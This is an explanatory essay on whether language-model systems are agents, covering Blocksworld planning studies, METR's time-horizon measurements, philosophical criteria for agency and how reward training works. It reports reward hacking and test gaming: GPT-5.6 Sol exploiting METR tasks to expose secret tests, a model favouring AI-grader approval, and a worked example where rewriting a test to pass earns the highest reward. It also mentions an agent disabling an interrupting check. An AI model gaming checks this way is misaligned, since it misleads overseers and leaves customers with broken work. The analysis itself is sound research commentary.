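In September 2024 Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out steps before they answer. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, on which no earlier model had reached 5%. But it solved only about 24% of larger problems that needed plans of 20 to 40 steps. It identified 27% of problems with no solution as unsolvable, and often supplied a plan for the others.

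A model that only retrieved plans could not have solved half of the disguised problems, since there was almost nothing to retrieve. The gap of 45 percentage points between the two versions still shows that names affected the model's performance, which they would not do for a program that worked purely from the rules. A year later the planning researchers Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp gave GPT-5 harder problems from a planning competition. It solved about as many as LAMA, a well-established planning program. Disguising the problems still lowered the scores of all the language models they tested, but by less than in earlier studies.

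Meanwhile, Kambhampati's group had used the validator to give GPT-4 feedback on the errors in each plan, letting it try again up to 15 times. This raised its success rate to 82% on ordinary Blocksworld, but only to about 10% on the disguised version. The setup is close to the second calculation above, in which the system detects every error, except that here a separate program detected them. When GPT-4 checked its own plans on one set of 100 problems, it ended with 55 correct plans, compared with 88 when the validator checked them. It approved 38 of the 45 wrong plans.

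### A goal under a new description

Constantin, a writer with a doctorate in mathematics, published *Why I Am Not an AI Doomer* in April 2023, when AutoGPT was a few weeks old. She argued that an AI would need to understand causes to pursue a goal against human resistance. Umbrellas and rain go together in text, but an agent that wants rain has to know that opening an umbrella won't bring it. She also thought a dangerous agent's goal would have to stay fixed when its way of describing the world changed. She thought the models of the time met neither requirement, and that the field wasn't close to building ones that did.

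A booking agent shows why the second requirement is hard to meet. Suppose the agent represents the world as records in a database, and its goal is a record that reads "Lisbon, Friday, confirmed". Then it learns that the record describes a seat on an aircraft, and that it can edit the record itself. Editing is the quickest way to succeed if its goal was about the record, but useless if its goal was about the traveller. Both goals led to the same behaviour before the agent learned this, so an observer could not have told which one it had.

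Mystery Blocksworld tests a simple form of this, because the prompt gives the goal in the new vocabulary, so the model never has to translate it from the old one. A fuller test would let the agent discover a new description partway through its work. Something like this happened in METR's evaluations in 2026, although nobody designed them for this purpose.

### From twelve tasks to a time horizon

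In the summer of 2023, ARC Evals, the testing group of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, published the first systematic trial of language-model agents on practical tasks. The group built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks that an AI might need to do to obtain resources, copy itself to new computers and cope with what it found there. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a set of files to setting up an open-source language model on a new server and carrying out a targeted phishing attack. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on a few others. The researchers warned that the results gave little assurance about the next generation of models.

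Twelve tasks can show that an agent is weak, but not how fast it is improving. ARC Evals became an independent organisation, METR, whose *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) proposed a scale that measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. METR noted that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps, as LeCun's formula would predict. It also judged that they couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote assistant's.

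METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the organisation updates as it tests new models, describes the procedure:

1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has only an expert's estimate.
2. METR puts the model in a scaffold (ReAct is one of several it uses) and runs it six times on each task.
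3. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the test.
4. METR fits a curve to the results and reads off the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. If a task takes a person time t, the agent's predicted chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon means that the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person two hours. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster than the person would.

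GPT-3's horizon was about 9 seconds, and GPT-4's was about 4 minutes. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. All of these models write one token at a time. If LeCun's e were a fixed property of such models, the horizon would have stayed near the 4 minutes it had reached when he gave his talk. It grew about 180-fold in three years, so his claim that only a redesign could help was wrong for tasks of this kind.

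Forecasters who expected growth were also too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits Ajeya Cotra's guess in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who was working at METR by March, did not take that estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

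The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) had revised the suite that January, raising the number of tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. If an agent succeeds at most of these, the suite provides little evidence of the agent's limit, and METR described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated in its next progress report. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

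### Three numbers for one model

Cheating caused a different problem for the method in June 2026. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. METR defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using an approach that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the contents of the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

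METR had to decide how to score these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

The middle estimate has such a huge interval because discarding the runs left no data at all for several of the most informative long tasks. METR called none of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR said it had changed no conclusions as a result.)

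Someone who wants to know whether the model can finish long tasks might reasonably prefer the first number, 11.3 hours, because a customer who asks for a working program doesn't want a copy of the answer key. But that number may understate the model's skill, since the model might have been able to finish honestly some of the tasks it cheated on. The third number measures how well the model can get a pass by any available means, including cheating.

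Cheating of this sort is also evidence that Constantin's claim that the models lack causal understanding no longer holds for software. The task is posed as a programming problem, but to extract the answer, the model has to treat it as a set of files and a scoring program that somebody put on a computer, and know which action would expose which file. Long debugging tasks also require this practical causal knowledge, since the agent must change one thing and see what else changes.

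The result for her point about goals is stranger. When the description changed, the model kept pursuing a passing score, like the booking agent that edits the record, rather than the goal the task's designers intended. METR cautions that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a few such runs don't establish what the model would pursue elsewhere.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Megan Kinniment had also led the 2023 ARC Evals study. The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6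 months. The new figures are less reliable than the old ones because most of the human times in the suite are estimates, as few people will take a week-long timed test.

### Does a constant failure rate fit?

Time horizons also make it possible to check the shape of LeCun's formula, apart from its pessimism. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, did this in May 2025 in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* He suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing during each minute that a task would take a person. Its success rate would then decay like a radioactive substance:

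S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the compounding formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. It makes a prediction that doesn't depend on how good the model is. The 80% horizon is the length t at which S(t) = 0.8, so

t / h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

Under Ord's formula, an agent that succeeds half the time at one-hour tasks should succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 19 minutes. Ord thought the formula fitted METR's early data fairly well, but he offered it as a hypothesis and noted that people's success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than it predicts.

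METR has published both horizons for many models. The figures for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from its revised task suite, and the others come from the original one.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36 s | 12 s | 10 s | 0.28 |
| GPT-4 | 4 min | just over 1 min | 37 s | about 0.15 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
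| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 |

All five ratios are below 0.32. The ratio for Opus 4.6 is the least certain because it uses METR's first estimate, and a later correction helped lower the 50% horizon to about 12 hours. If the 80% horizon did not change, the corrected ratio would be about 0.09. Even a 50% horizon of 5.3 hours, the bottom of Cotra's interval, would give a ratio of only 0.20.

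So the agents fail at short tasks more often than their results on long tasks would imply if the failure rate were constant. The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for a model. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ord's formula gives it a 40% to 63% chance of success on any task in this range. With six runs per task, it should then succeed every time on at most 7% of the tasks and fail every time on at most 5%.

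Many of GPT-5's failures therefore came from things it didn't know how to do, rather than from bad luck on one of many steps, so retrying wouldn't have helped. This counts against both LeCun's view that errors are random and the optimistic calculation that gives each retry a fresh 99% chance of success.

Success on long tasks also falls more slowly than the formula predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of tasks from the company's own research that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the failure rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so agents would have completed only 21% of the longer tasks. In March the corresponding rates were 23% and 13%, and the formula predicts 5% for the longer tasks. The longer tasks may differ in kind from the shorter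 ones, so this isn't a clean test, but the result is consistent with METR's data.

### The reliability that remains missing

A system with a horizon of a work week still fails half the time at tasks of that length. A tool that fails this often is useless for many purposes, such as booking flights, but a programmer may be happy with it if tests expose the failures within minutes.

People who care about reliability would want to know the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, but METR doesn't report it. Measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and one or two broken tasks could change the result. Any estimate would be uncertain, because the two formulas give different answers. GPT-5's widely reported 50% horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes. Assuming a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about two minutes, while extending METR's curve through the 50% and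 80% horizons gives about half a minute.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. If that is right, the reliability problem that sceptics point to is temporary, and agents will eventually be as dependable on one-hour tasks as they now are on one-minute tasks. But people who judge agents by their 50% horizons will think they are that dependable long before they are.

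### Benchmark tasks and real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and usually a program that scores the result. METR says its two-hour tasks are best compared with what a new hire or freelancer, who lacks an experienced employee's knowledge of the project, could do in two hours. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* discusses the complaint that the tasks are unrealistic. It notes that the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, called the benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AIs.

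In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam tries to measure the gap. He calculated 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google from the success rates the companies published for their own staff's work. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolations of METR's trend gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also argues that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than these extrapolations predict.

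The gap is real, but part of it comes from whose time is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. The choice of an 80% success rate also matters, because success falls so gradually as tasks get longer. At 50%, the comparison is between a work week on METR's tasks and around two to four hours on OpenAI's, a gap of roughly 13 times before adjusting for expert speed.

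In OpenAI's breakdown by type of work, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that required writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that success was 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure, and that work that looks finished can need substantial correction by a person. Researchers still value the agents highly. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power.

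The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities. This is compatible with METR's long horizons, because those require a model to finish only half the tasks, which is a lower standard than an employee's. But it shows that a horizon of a week does not mean a model can do a week of a colleague's work.

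### Who does the checking?

Kambhampati's group had argued that a language model can propose plans but needs an external checker to verify them. Reasoning models weakened this claim, since o1-preview solved nearly all the ordinary Blocksworld problems by itself. Kambhampati replies that the checking now happens during training. Companies reward a model for answers that a program has confirmed, so the model learns from those checks and depends less on the checker afterwards. That may well be right, but an explanation of how the models learned to plan isn't evidence that they can't.

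The argument does predict where language models should stay weak. Training of this kind works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can confirm the answer, and is harder to apply where success is vague or takes years to appear. METR's November suite included such tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI forecasts, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

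There are only a few of these tasks, so they are weak evidence about the rate of progress. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier METR had placed every model clearly below it. A critic who concludes that models will never acquire judgement is making the same kind of claim that LeCun made about long answers, and likewise needs evidence that the limit is permanent.

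Checking can also go wrong because a model that learns from a checker may learn what satisfies the checker, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating showed. Zvi makes this complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He says it solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, drawn partly from other users' reactions, but the problem he describes is no longer that the model loses its way after a hundred steps.

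## Whether the network, the character or the whole system is the agent

By 2026 people were leaving programs built on language models to write software for hours at a time, which made it hard to argue that nothing in such a system pursued a goal. The most common response was to narrow the old claim and say that the model is not an agent but a system built on it can be. Chalmers had anticipated this distinction in 2020 when he called GPT-3 an engine that could drive many agents.

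The narrower claim, that the network itself is not an agent, is easy to defend because a whole can do things that none of its parts can. For example, no single part of an aeroplane can fly. The claim can therefore remain true of the network whatever the whole system does.

But the narrower claim no longer supports the old conclusion about safety, because customers don't use bare networks. Whether a booking system can empty a bank account depends on the instructions in its prompt, the tools in its scaffold and who has to approve a payment. Even if a company could prove that its network has no goals, a bank would want to know those things before connecting the network to its accounts.

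The revision also needs an account of what turns a network and a scaffold into an agent. In the engineering sense of "agent", a loop with tools and a goal is enough. Most philosophers require more, but they disagree about what else an agent needs.

### Something to lose

The strictest conditions are the three that Barandiaran and Almendros took from the study of living things. An agent must maintain itself (individuality), have norms that follow from maintaining itself (normativity) and be the source of its interactions with its surroundings (interactional asymmetry). They don't require a metabolism, because a person's habits can also form a pattern that sustains itself. Their example is a philosopher who struggles to get a sentence about GPT right because he thinks of himself as a philosopher.

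Individuality is hard even to apply to a language model, because it is unclear what the individual would be. Barandiaran and Almendros consider the text passing through the network, the fixed operations that transform it, and the hardware, which doesn't depend on what it computes or on whether it computes anything. None of these three candidates produces or repairs itself.

A model does not meet the normativity condition because nothing is good or bad for it. Poison can kill a bacterium, but a high prediction loss does not destroy a network. Barandiaran and Almendros cite as evidence that a model never realises its mistake unless someone prompts it to. That claim is now outdated, since reasoning models often revise their own steps and coding agents receive failed test results without anyone asking. Models still don't meet the condition, though, because a failed test is bad for the customer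 and not for the model.

Interactional asymmetry distinguishes doing something from having it happen to you. When a nurse looks after a patient, the care serves the patient's goals, but the nurse is the one acting. Barandiaran and Almendros think a language model is passive in much the same way, because a prompt sets it going and it then proceeds to its output like a ball rolling downhill.

Barandiaran and Almendros consider five additions that engineers use to turn chatbots into agents: longer memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools, and several models working together. These help only with interactional asymmetry, so they still call the resulting system an automaton. They concede that if "autonomous agent" means only an automatic system that completes a series of tasks efficiently, a language model with the right additions may already qualify.

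Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, start from the same school of thought, called enactivism, but make a more limited claim. They deny that language models are linguistic agents "the way humans are". In their view a language is something people do together, and a collection of text is only a trace of it. Doing it takes three things that models lack:

- **Embodiment.** Speakers have bodies, which give them reasons to talk and a shared world to point to when words fail.
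- **Participation.** Speakers build meaning together, by repairing each other's mistakes and taking up each other's new words.
- **Precariousness.** Speakers have something at stake. In the technical sense this is the tendency of a self-producing system to run down unless it acts. The paper also uses "precarity" for people's vulnerability to injustice, exploitation or injury in social life.

Birhane and McGann's main example is "algospeak", the vocabulary that people invent to get past automatic moderation on social media, such as "unalive" for "dead". The speakers need to discuss death, moderation stops them from doing so openly, and others in the same position understand the new word. A model could swap the words if a user told it to, but Birhane and McGann doubt that it would invent them, since it is under no pressure to keep a conversation going.

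Some of Birhane and McGann's evidence concerns behaviour that engineers can change. They cite a finding that people ask for clarification about every 84 seconds in ordinary conversation, and suggest that models hardly ever do. OpenAI's Operator, released six months later, often stopped to ask for confirmation, though it had no more at stake than ChatGPT. They also argue that a model's text has no reliable relationship to the real world and no way to form one. This does not describe a coding agent well, since it runs the code it writes and reads the error messages. Birhane and McGann allow that engineers might one day build artificial linguistic agents, but say that fluent text could never be evidence that they had.

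### Acting without understanding

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, drew almost the opposite conclusion from similar premises. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he agrees that language models don't think, reason or understand, but takes their success to show that acting successfully doesn't require any of this. He argues that ChatGPT, unlike a sea wave, can learn to improve its effect on the world, and he connects this with its training by reinforcement learning.

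Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), replies that ChatGPT doesn't produce meaningful texts by itself, because a user has to write a suitable prompt, judge the answer and correct it. If anything acts here, it is the user and the model together, with the user in charge, and this combined system has some intelligence because the user is intelligent.

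Van Lier also thinks Floridi uses "agent" too loosely. In a 2004 paper, Floridi and Jeff Sanders counted anything that initiates a change in its environment as an agent. They wrote that on this definition there is no difference between a man called Jan and an earthquake. Van Lier objects that the word "cause" or "force" would then work just as well.

The objection works against the 2004 definition, but the contrast with the sea wave already excludes earthquakes. That contrast raises another difficulty, because a finished model's weights stay fixed. If agency requires learning, ChatGPT was an agent mainly while OpenAI was training it. Floridi could correctly answer that ChatGPT adapts within a conversation, but that adaptation lasts only as long as the conversation's text does.

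Floridi and Sanders also gave three criteria for artificial agents: interactivity, autonomy and adaptivity. *From AI to Octopi and Back* argues that an octopus's tentacles meet all three but aren't agents. If that is right, a part can meet the criteria when only the whole animal is an agent, and the same might be true of a language model inside a larger system.

Van Lier proposes, drawing on the philosopher Helen Steward, that an agent is something that things can be "up to". An animal has to eat, for example, but it settles when, by which route and how fast. What it can settle depends on its nature, its surroundings and, van Lier adds, its personal history. Its behaviour follows stable patterns, but it can always depart from them. Van Lier calls this combination "indeterminate determinability", a phrase borrowed from Edmund Husserl.

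Van Lier applies this to a self-driving laboratory, in which an AI forms hypotheses and a robot tests them. One can call the laboratory autonomous, because it does work that only researchers could do before, or a higher level of automation, because its designers fixed how it works. Van Lier leaves the choice open, and does the same for language models. A model's probabilities form a pattern, and drawing from them at random produces departures from it, but it is unclear whether the model can decline to answer or whether its training amounts to a personal history.

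The random draw is a weak basis for agency. It disappears at a temperature of zero, and it would be odd if that setting determined whether the model was an agent. Van Lier requires that the agent itself settle what it does, and a random number generator doesn't help the model meet that requirement.

### Staying the same agent

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, attack the revision directly. Their subtitle is "Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents", and they argue that a language model in a scaffold struggles to meet any criterion of agency. Before anyone can credit an agent with plans, they say, there must be some one thing to credit. They set four conditions:

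- **Identifiability:** an observer can tell the agent apart from its surroundings and from other agents.
- **Continuity:** it remains the same agent throughout a run.
- **Persistence:** it is the same agent in separate runs, and small disturbances don't dissolve it.
- **Consistency:** its descriptions and actions don't contradict one another.

Four features of language models make it hard to identify the agent: the network keeps nothing between calls, gives different answers to the same prompt, reacts strongly to small changes of wording, and receives all its information about the world as tokens. Perrier and Bennett argue that scaffolds hide these features without removing them. A memory store only adds text to the prompt, and the model's next output may contradict it. Two agents can share a network and part of a memory store, which makes it unclear whether they are separate agents. Tools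 leave a useful log, but the same instruction may trigger a different action in another context. They write that a single contradictory token in a long plan "can unravel the entire plan".

The first of these features belongs to the network and not to the system. A laptop's processor also depends on separate memory, yet the laptop can keep a document. Perrier and Bennett could answer that a language model, unlike a processor, may misread its notes. That is a fair reply, but the objection then depends on how often models do so. If single tokens usually wrecked plans, the time horizons that METR measured could not have grown from minutes to many hours. Perrier and Bennett say that how far these features undermine agency is largely an empirical question. They recommend measuring the stability of an agent's identity before, during and after deployment, but their paper contains no such measurements.

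### Agency from training, and agency by degrees

Patrick Butlin, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and systems trained by supervised learning are not. In supervised learning, which includes next-token prediction, a system learns to give a better output for each separate input. In reinforcement learning, an output can be valuable because of what it leads to, so a chess program may learn to give up a pawn because this tends to win the game later. Butlin treats this sensitivity to later effects as the mark of agency.

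By Butlin's standard, a base model isn't an agent, but a network that has learned from rewards on long tasks may be one even without a scaffold. This contradicts the revised view that only the whole system is an agent. ReAct is a hard case for the standard because its model, PaLM, had only learned to predict text. Anyone who applies the standard strictly has to say that the system behaved like an agent even though PaLM wasn't one.

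Butlin (2023) went further, arguing that reinforcement learners that model their environment and search ahead can act for reasons. Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025), objects that acting for reasons, as philosophers usually understand it, requires the reasons to be the system's own. Dung proposes that a system meets this requirement only if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them.

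Dung doesn't make this a condition of all agency. It is one of five dimensions, and a system can rank high on some and low on others:

1. Goal-directedness is aiming for certain states in many situations and maintaining them against disturbance.
2. Autonomy is functioning without somebody else's intervention and, at a higher level, relying on what one has learned.
3. Efficacy is affecting the world without somebody else as a go-between.
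4. Planning is making decisions that depend on one another over a long period.
5. Intentionality is acting for reasons.

A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, ranks high on everything except efficacy. A language model without tools also lacks efficacy because it only outputs text, and ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because it does nothing until someone prompts it. A scaffold raises efficacy by adding tools and autonomy by running the model in a loop. The lowest level of autonomy is easy to add, since a timer that sends ChatGPT a prompt every hour would supply some of it.

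Dung is less convincing on base models. He says the best way to predict their behavior is to attribute to them the goal of predicting text accurately, but his definition requires a system to maintain the state it aims for. When randomly sampling an unlikely word sends a story off course, a base model continues from there and doesn't try to bring the story back to something more predictable.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways, and allows that artificial systems could have this ability. A language model can often predict what deleting a file would do. That counts only if the prediction affects the model's choice, and the test that Kenton and colleagues proposed could show whether it does.

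### Four cases

The differences between these conditions are easier to see in particular cases:

- A base model continues a story about a detective and a thief.
- A chat assistant without tools helps a tenant write to a landlord.
- A coding agent spends eight hours moving a shop's billing program to a new database. Whenever its context window is nearly full, it writes notes on what works, what fails and what to do next, and the scaffold starts a new prompt with those notes.
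- A bakery company has outlived its founders.

None of these writers works through all four, so the table applies their conditions and doesn't report their verdicts.

| Condition | Story | Chat assistant | Coding agent | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintains itself and has its own norms (Barandiaran and Almendros) | No | No | No | Largely |
| Is the source of its interactions (Barandiaran and Almendros) | No | Barely | Partly | Yes |
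| Has a body, takes part and has something at stake (Birhane and McGann) | No | No | No | Has stakes, but bodies only through its staff |
| Persists as one thing (Perrier and Bennett) | No | Weakly | As far as its notes are reliable | Yes, by law |
| Learned from the later effects of its outputs (Butlin) | No | Depends on its training | Usually | Yes, from its results |
| Affects the world without a go-between (Dung) | No | No | Yes, on computers | Yes |

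The story is an easy case because its detective and thief have aims but can't do anything outside it, and the network is an agent only under Floridi's broadest definition.

Van Lier's collaborative agent fits the chat assistant best, because the tenant supplies the complaint, rejects a paragraph that sounds rude and decides whether to send the letter. The concept fits the coding agent much less well, because the shop's owner may type one sentence at nine in the morning, look at the result at five and contribute nothing in between. One could still call the owner and the coding agent a pair with the owner in charge, but an employee with as little supervision would certainly count as an agent.

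The company has a stronger claim to agency than any of the language models, though it isn't alive. It sells bread to pay the bakers and repair the ovens it needs to make more, and it closes if it can't keep doing this. Insolvency is therefore bad for the company in roughly the way poison is bad for a bacterium. A critic can reply that the company gets its agency from the people in it. The coding agent can't get agency this way unless its network already has some.

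The example of the company also weakens an argument by Perrier and Bennett. They answer the objection that people and companies change too by saying that a company persists through reliable legal practices. But this means that an institution outside the company supplies its identity. A register could do the same for software by giving each agent a name, a set of permissions and a single log, whichever network is running. This would settle who is responsible for the agent and what to switch off, but it wouldn't make the agent's behaviour any steadier.

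### Which disagreements are about the word

Much of the dispute between Floridi and his critics is about the word "agent" rather than about what language models will do. Floridi describes the models as agency without intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros prefer to call them collective intelligence without agency, because the models draw on what so many people have written. Both descriptions are of a system that performs well and has no purposes of its own, and they give no reason to expect different behavior from it.

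Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium about agency in philosophy and AI, notes the same tension. AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility, while philosophers typically expect more of an agent. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, from Moritz College of Law, reports that Floridi later advised asking what kind of agents these systems are. That question keeps the word "agent" and shifts the argument to how to qualify it.

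The choice of word can still affect who seems responsible. If the coding agent deletes the shop's invoices, calling it the agent may make the company that sold it look uninvolved. For this kind of reason, Birhane and McGann insist that language models are tools, which express the values of whoever builds and deploys them. The worry is reasonable, but a company can be responsible for what an agent does. Employers often have to answer for what their staff do, even though the staff are agents.

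Other disagreements are about facts. Researchers can measure how often a system contradicts its own notes, whether it notices mistakes without help, and whether training has made it sensitive to the later effects of what it does.

Barandiaran and Almendros also suggest that a language model's lack of its own norms may be a safety feature, because a being that can create norms can revolt. But an agent without its own norms can still work against its owner while pursuing the goal it was given, for instance by switching off a check that keeps interrupting it. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's evaluations, and explaining this does not require assuming that it had anything to lose.

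### Changing one part at a time

For the coding agent, one can ask what would happen if somebody replaced one part at noon and left the rest alone.

If the operator replaces the network but keeps the notes and tools, the new network reads that the invoice tests are failing and carries on with the move to the new database, more or less skilfully than the old one. Tests of AutoGPT made a similar swap, running four models on the same tasks, and the success rates differed widely. If the operator keeps the network but replaces the notes with those of another project, the agent will work on that project instead, just as AutoGPT became ChaosGPT when someone changed its goal. If the operator removes only the tools, the model may still write that it has moved the database, but it will not have moved it.

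The skill belongs mostly to the network, and the effects depend on the whole system. The goal is in the text, so on Shanahan's role-play account it belongs to the character. The system is the best candidate for the agent because only the system has the skill, the effects and the goal. For an owner whose agent is misbehaving, knowing which part to change is more useful than knowing which of the three is the agent.

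Swapping the notes has this result only if the text alone contains the goal. If a network kept pursuing some aim regardless of which notes it received, that aim would belong to the network, and even the narrower claim would be false.

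## Whether later training gave models goals of their own

OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, so there was little reason to expect it to keep a goal from one prompt to the next. This reasoning doesn't apply to the models people use now, because companies have also trained them by rewarding high human ratings, programs that run, and answers that pass a check. Rewarding results in this way could give a model a goal that isn't in any prompt.

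### Scoring a whole run

Prediction training compares each token with a text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model produces a whole run of actions, and a program or a person then scores the run. Training adjusts the weights θ to increase the average score:

J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

Here τ, the trajectory, is the complete record of one run, including what the model wrote and what its tools returned. R(τ) is the reward for that run, and E is the average over the runs that a model with weights θ would produce.

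Suppose a shop's program charges sales tax twice, which makes a test fail. The model gets a reward of 1 if all the tests pass at the end and 0 if they don't. It could start in three ways (the numbers are invented):

| First move | Programmers in the training text who do this | Chance that the tests pass in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the most suspicious line at once | 79.9% | 30% |
| Read the failing test first | 20% | 60% |
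| Rewrite the test so that it accepts the wrong total | 0.1% | 99% |

The prediction loss is lowest when the model matches the frequencies in the middle column. A model that acted on those frequencies would pass the tests about 36% of the time. Reward training instead favours the move with the highest figure in the last column, however rarely people make it. Here that move is rewriting the test, even though customers would still pay double tax. If the developers notice and give such runs a reward of 0, the best first move is to read the failing test.

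A common method changes the weights in the direction

∇J = E[R(τ) Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(a_t | c_t)]

where a_t is what the model writes at step t and c_t is everything in its context at that point. Prediction training also raises log-probabilities, but those of text that people wrote. Here the text is the model's own, and the reward for the whole run multiplies the adjustment for every step. Opening a certain file at step 2 can become more likely because the tests passed at step 40. (Developers usually subtract an average reward, so that runs with below-average results make their steps less likely.)

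When a model is trained on multi-step tasks, its actions affect its later inputs, which never happens in prediction training. The context contains its earlier actions and their results, so if a model fixing a bug opens the right file, the faulty line is in its context at the next step. Training can therefore favour an action purely for what it makes possible later, which Butlin took to be the mark of agency. Training on human ratings of single replies is an intermediate case, because the model's early words affect its later ones, but the reply ends before anything outside it can respond.

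This doesn't mean that the network wants reward. The reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the weights, and the network usually doesn't receive it as input. Training strengthens whatever computation produced the successful runs. In the tax example, that could be a tendency to get the tax right, a tendency to get tests to pass, or just a set of useful habits. As long as an honest repair is the only way to pass, all of these lead to the same behaviour and earn the same reward.

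### Agency in the scaffold or in the weights

AutoGPT's goal was a sentence in its prompt, and its plans were written out as text. In 2023 some writers on AI safety argued that developers should keep building agents this way, because when the scaffold supplies the agency, people can read the system's plans and rewrite its goal. They warned that if training instead selects a network for its success at large tasks, the developers may not know what it has learned to pursue. They thought it was fine to train models to be honest or to give useful answers, but unwise to train them to achieve broad results in the world.

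The same writers saw two weaknesses in the plan. A system trained as a whole might outperform one with a readable scaffold, and competition would then favour it. The two kinds of agency could also occur together, in which case a network with its own goals might write misleading notes in the scaffold.

Developers did train their models on success at tasks. Yao and colleagues took a step in this direction in 2022 by training small models to reproduce successful ReAct runs. In June 2026 METR still used a ReAct scaffold to test GPT-5.6 Sol, so much of the improvement since 2023 must have come from the models rather than from more elaborate scaffolds. It is harder to say how much of it came from reward training and how much from better prediction. But deleting a sentence from the prompt no longer removes everything that might direct the system's behaviour.

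### Does competence require wanting?

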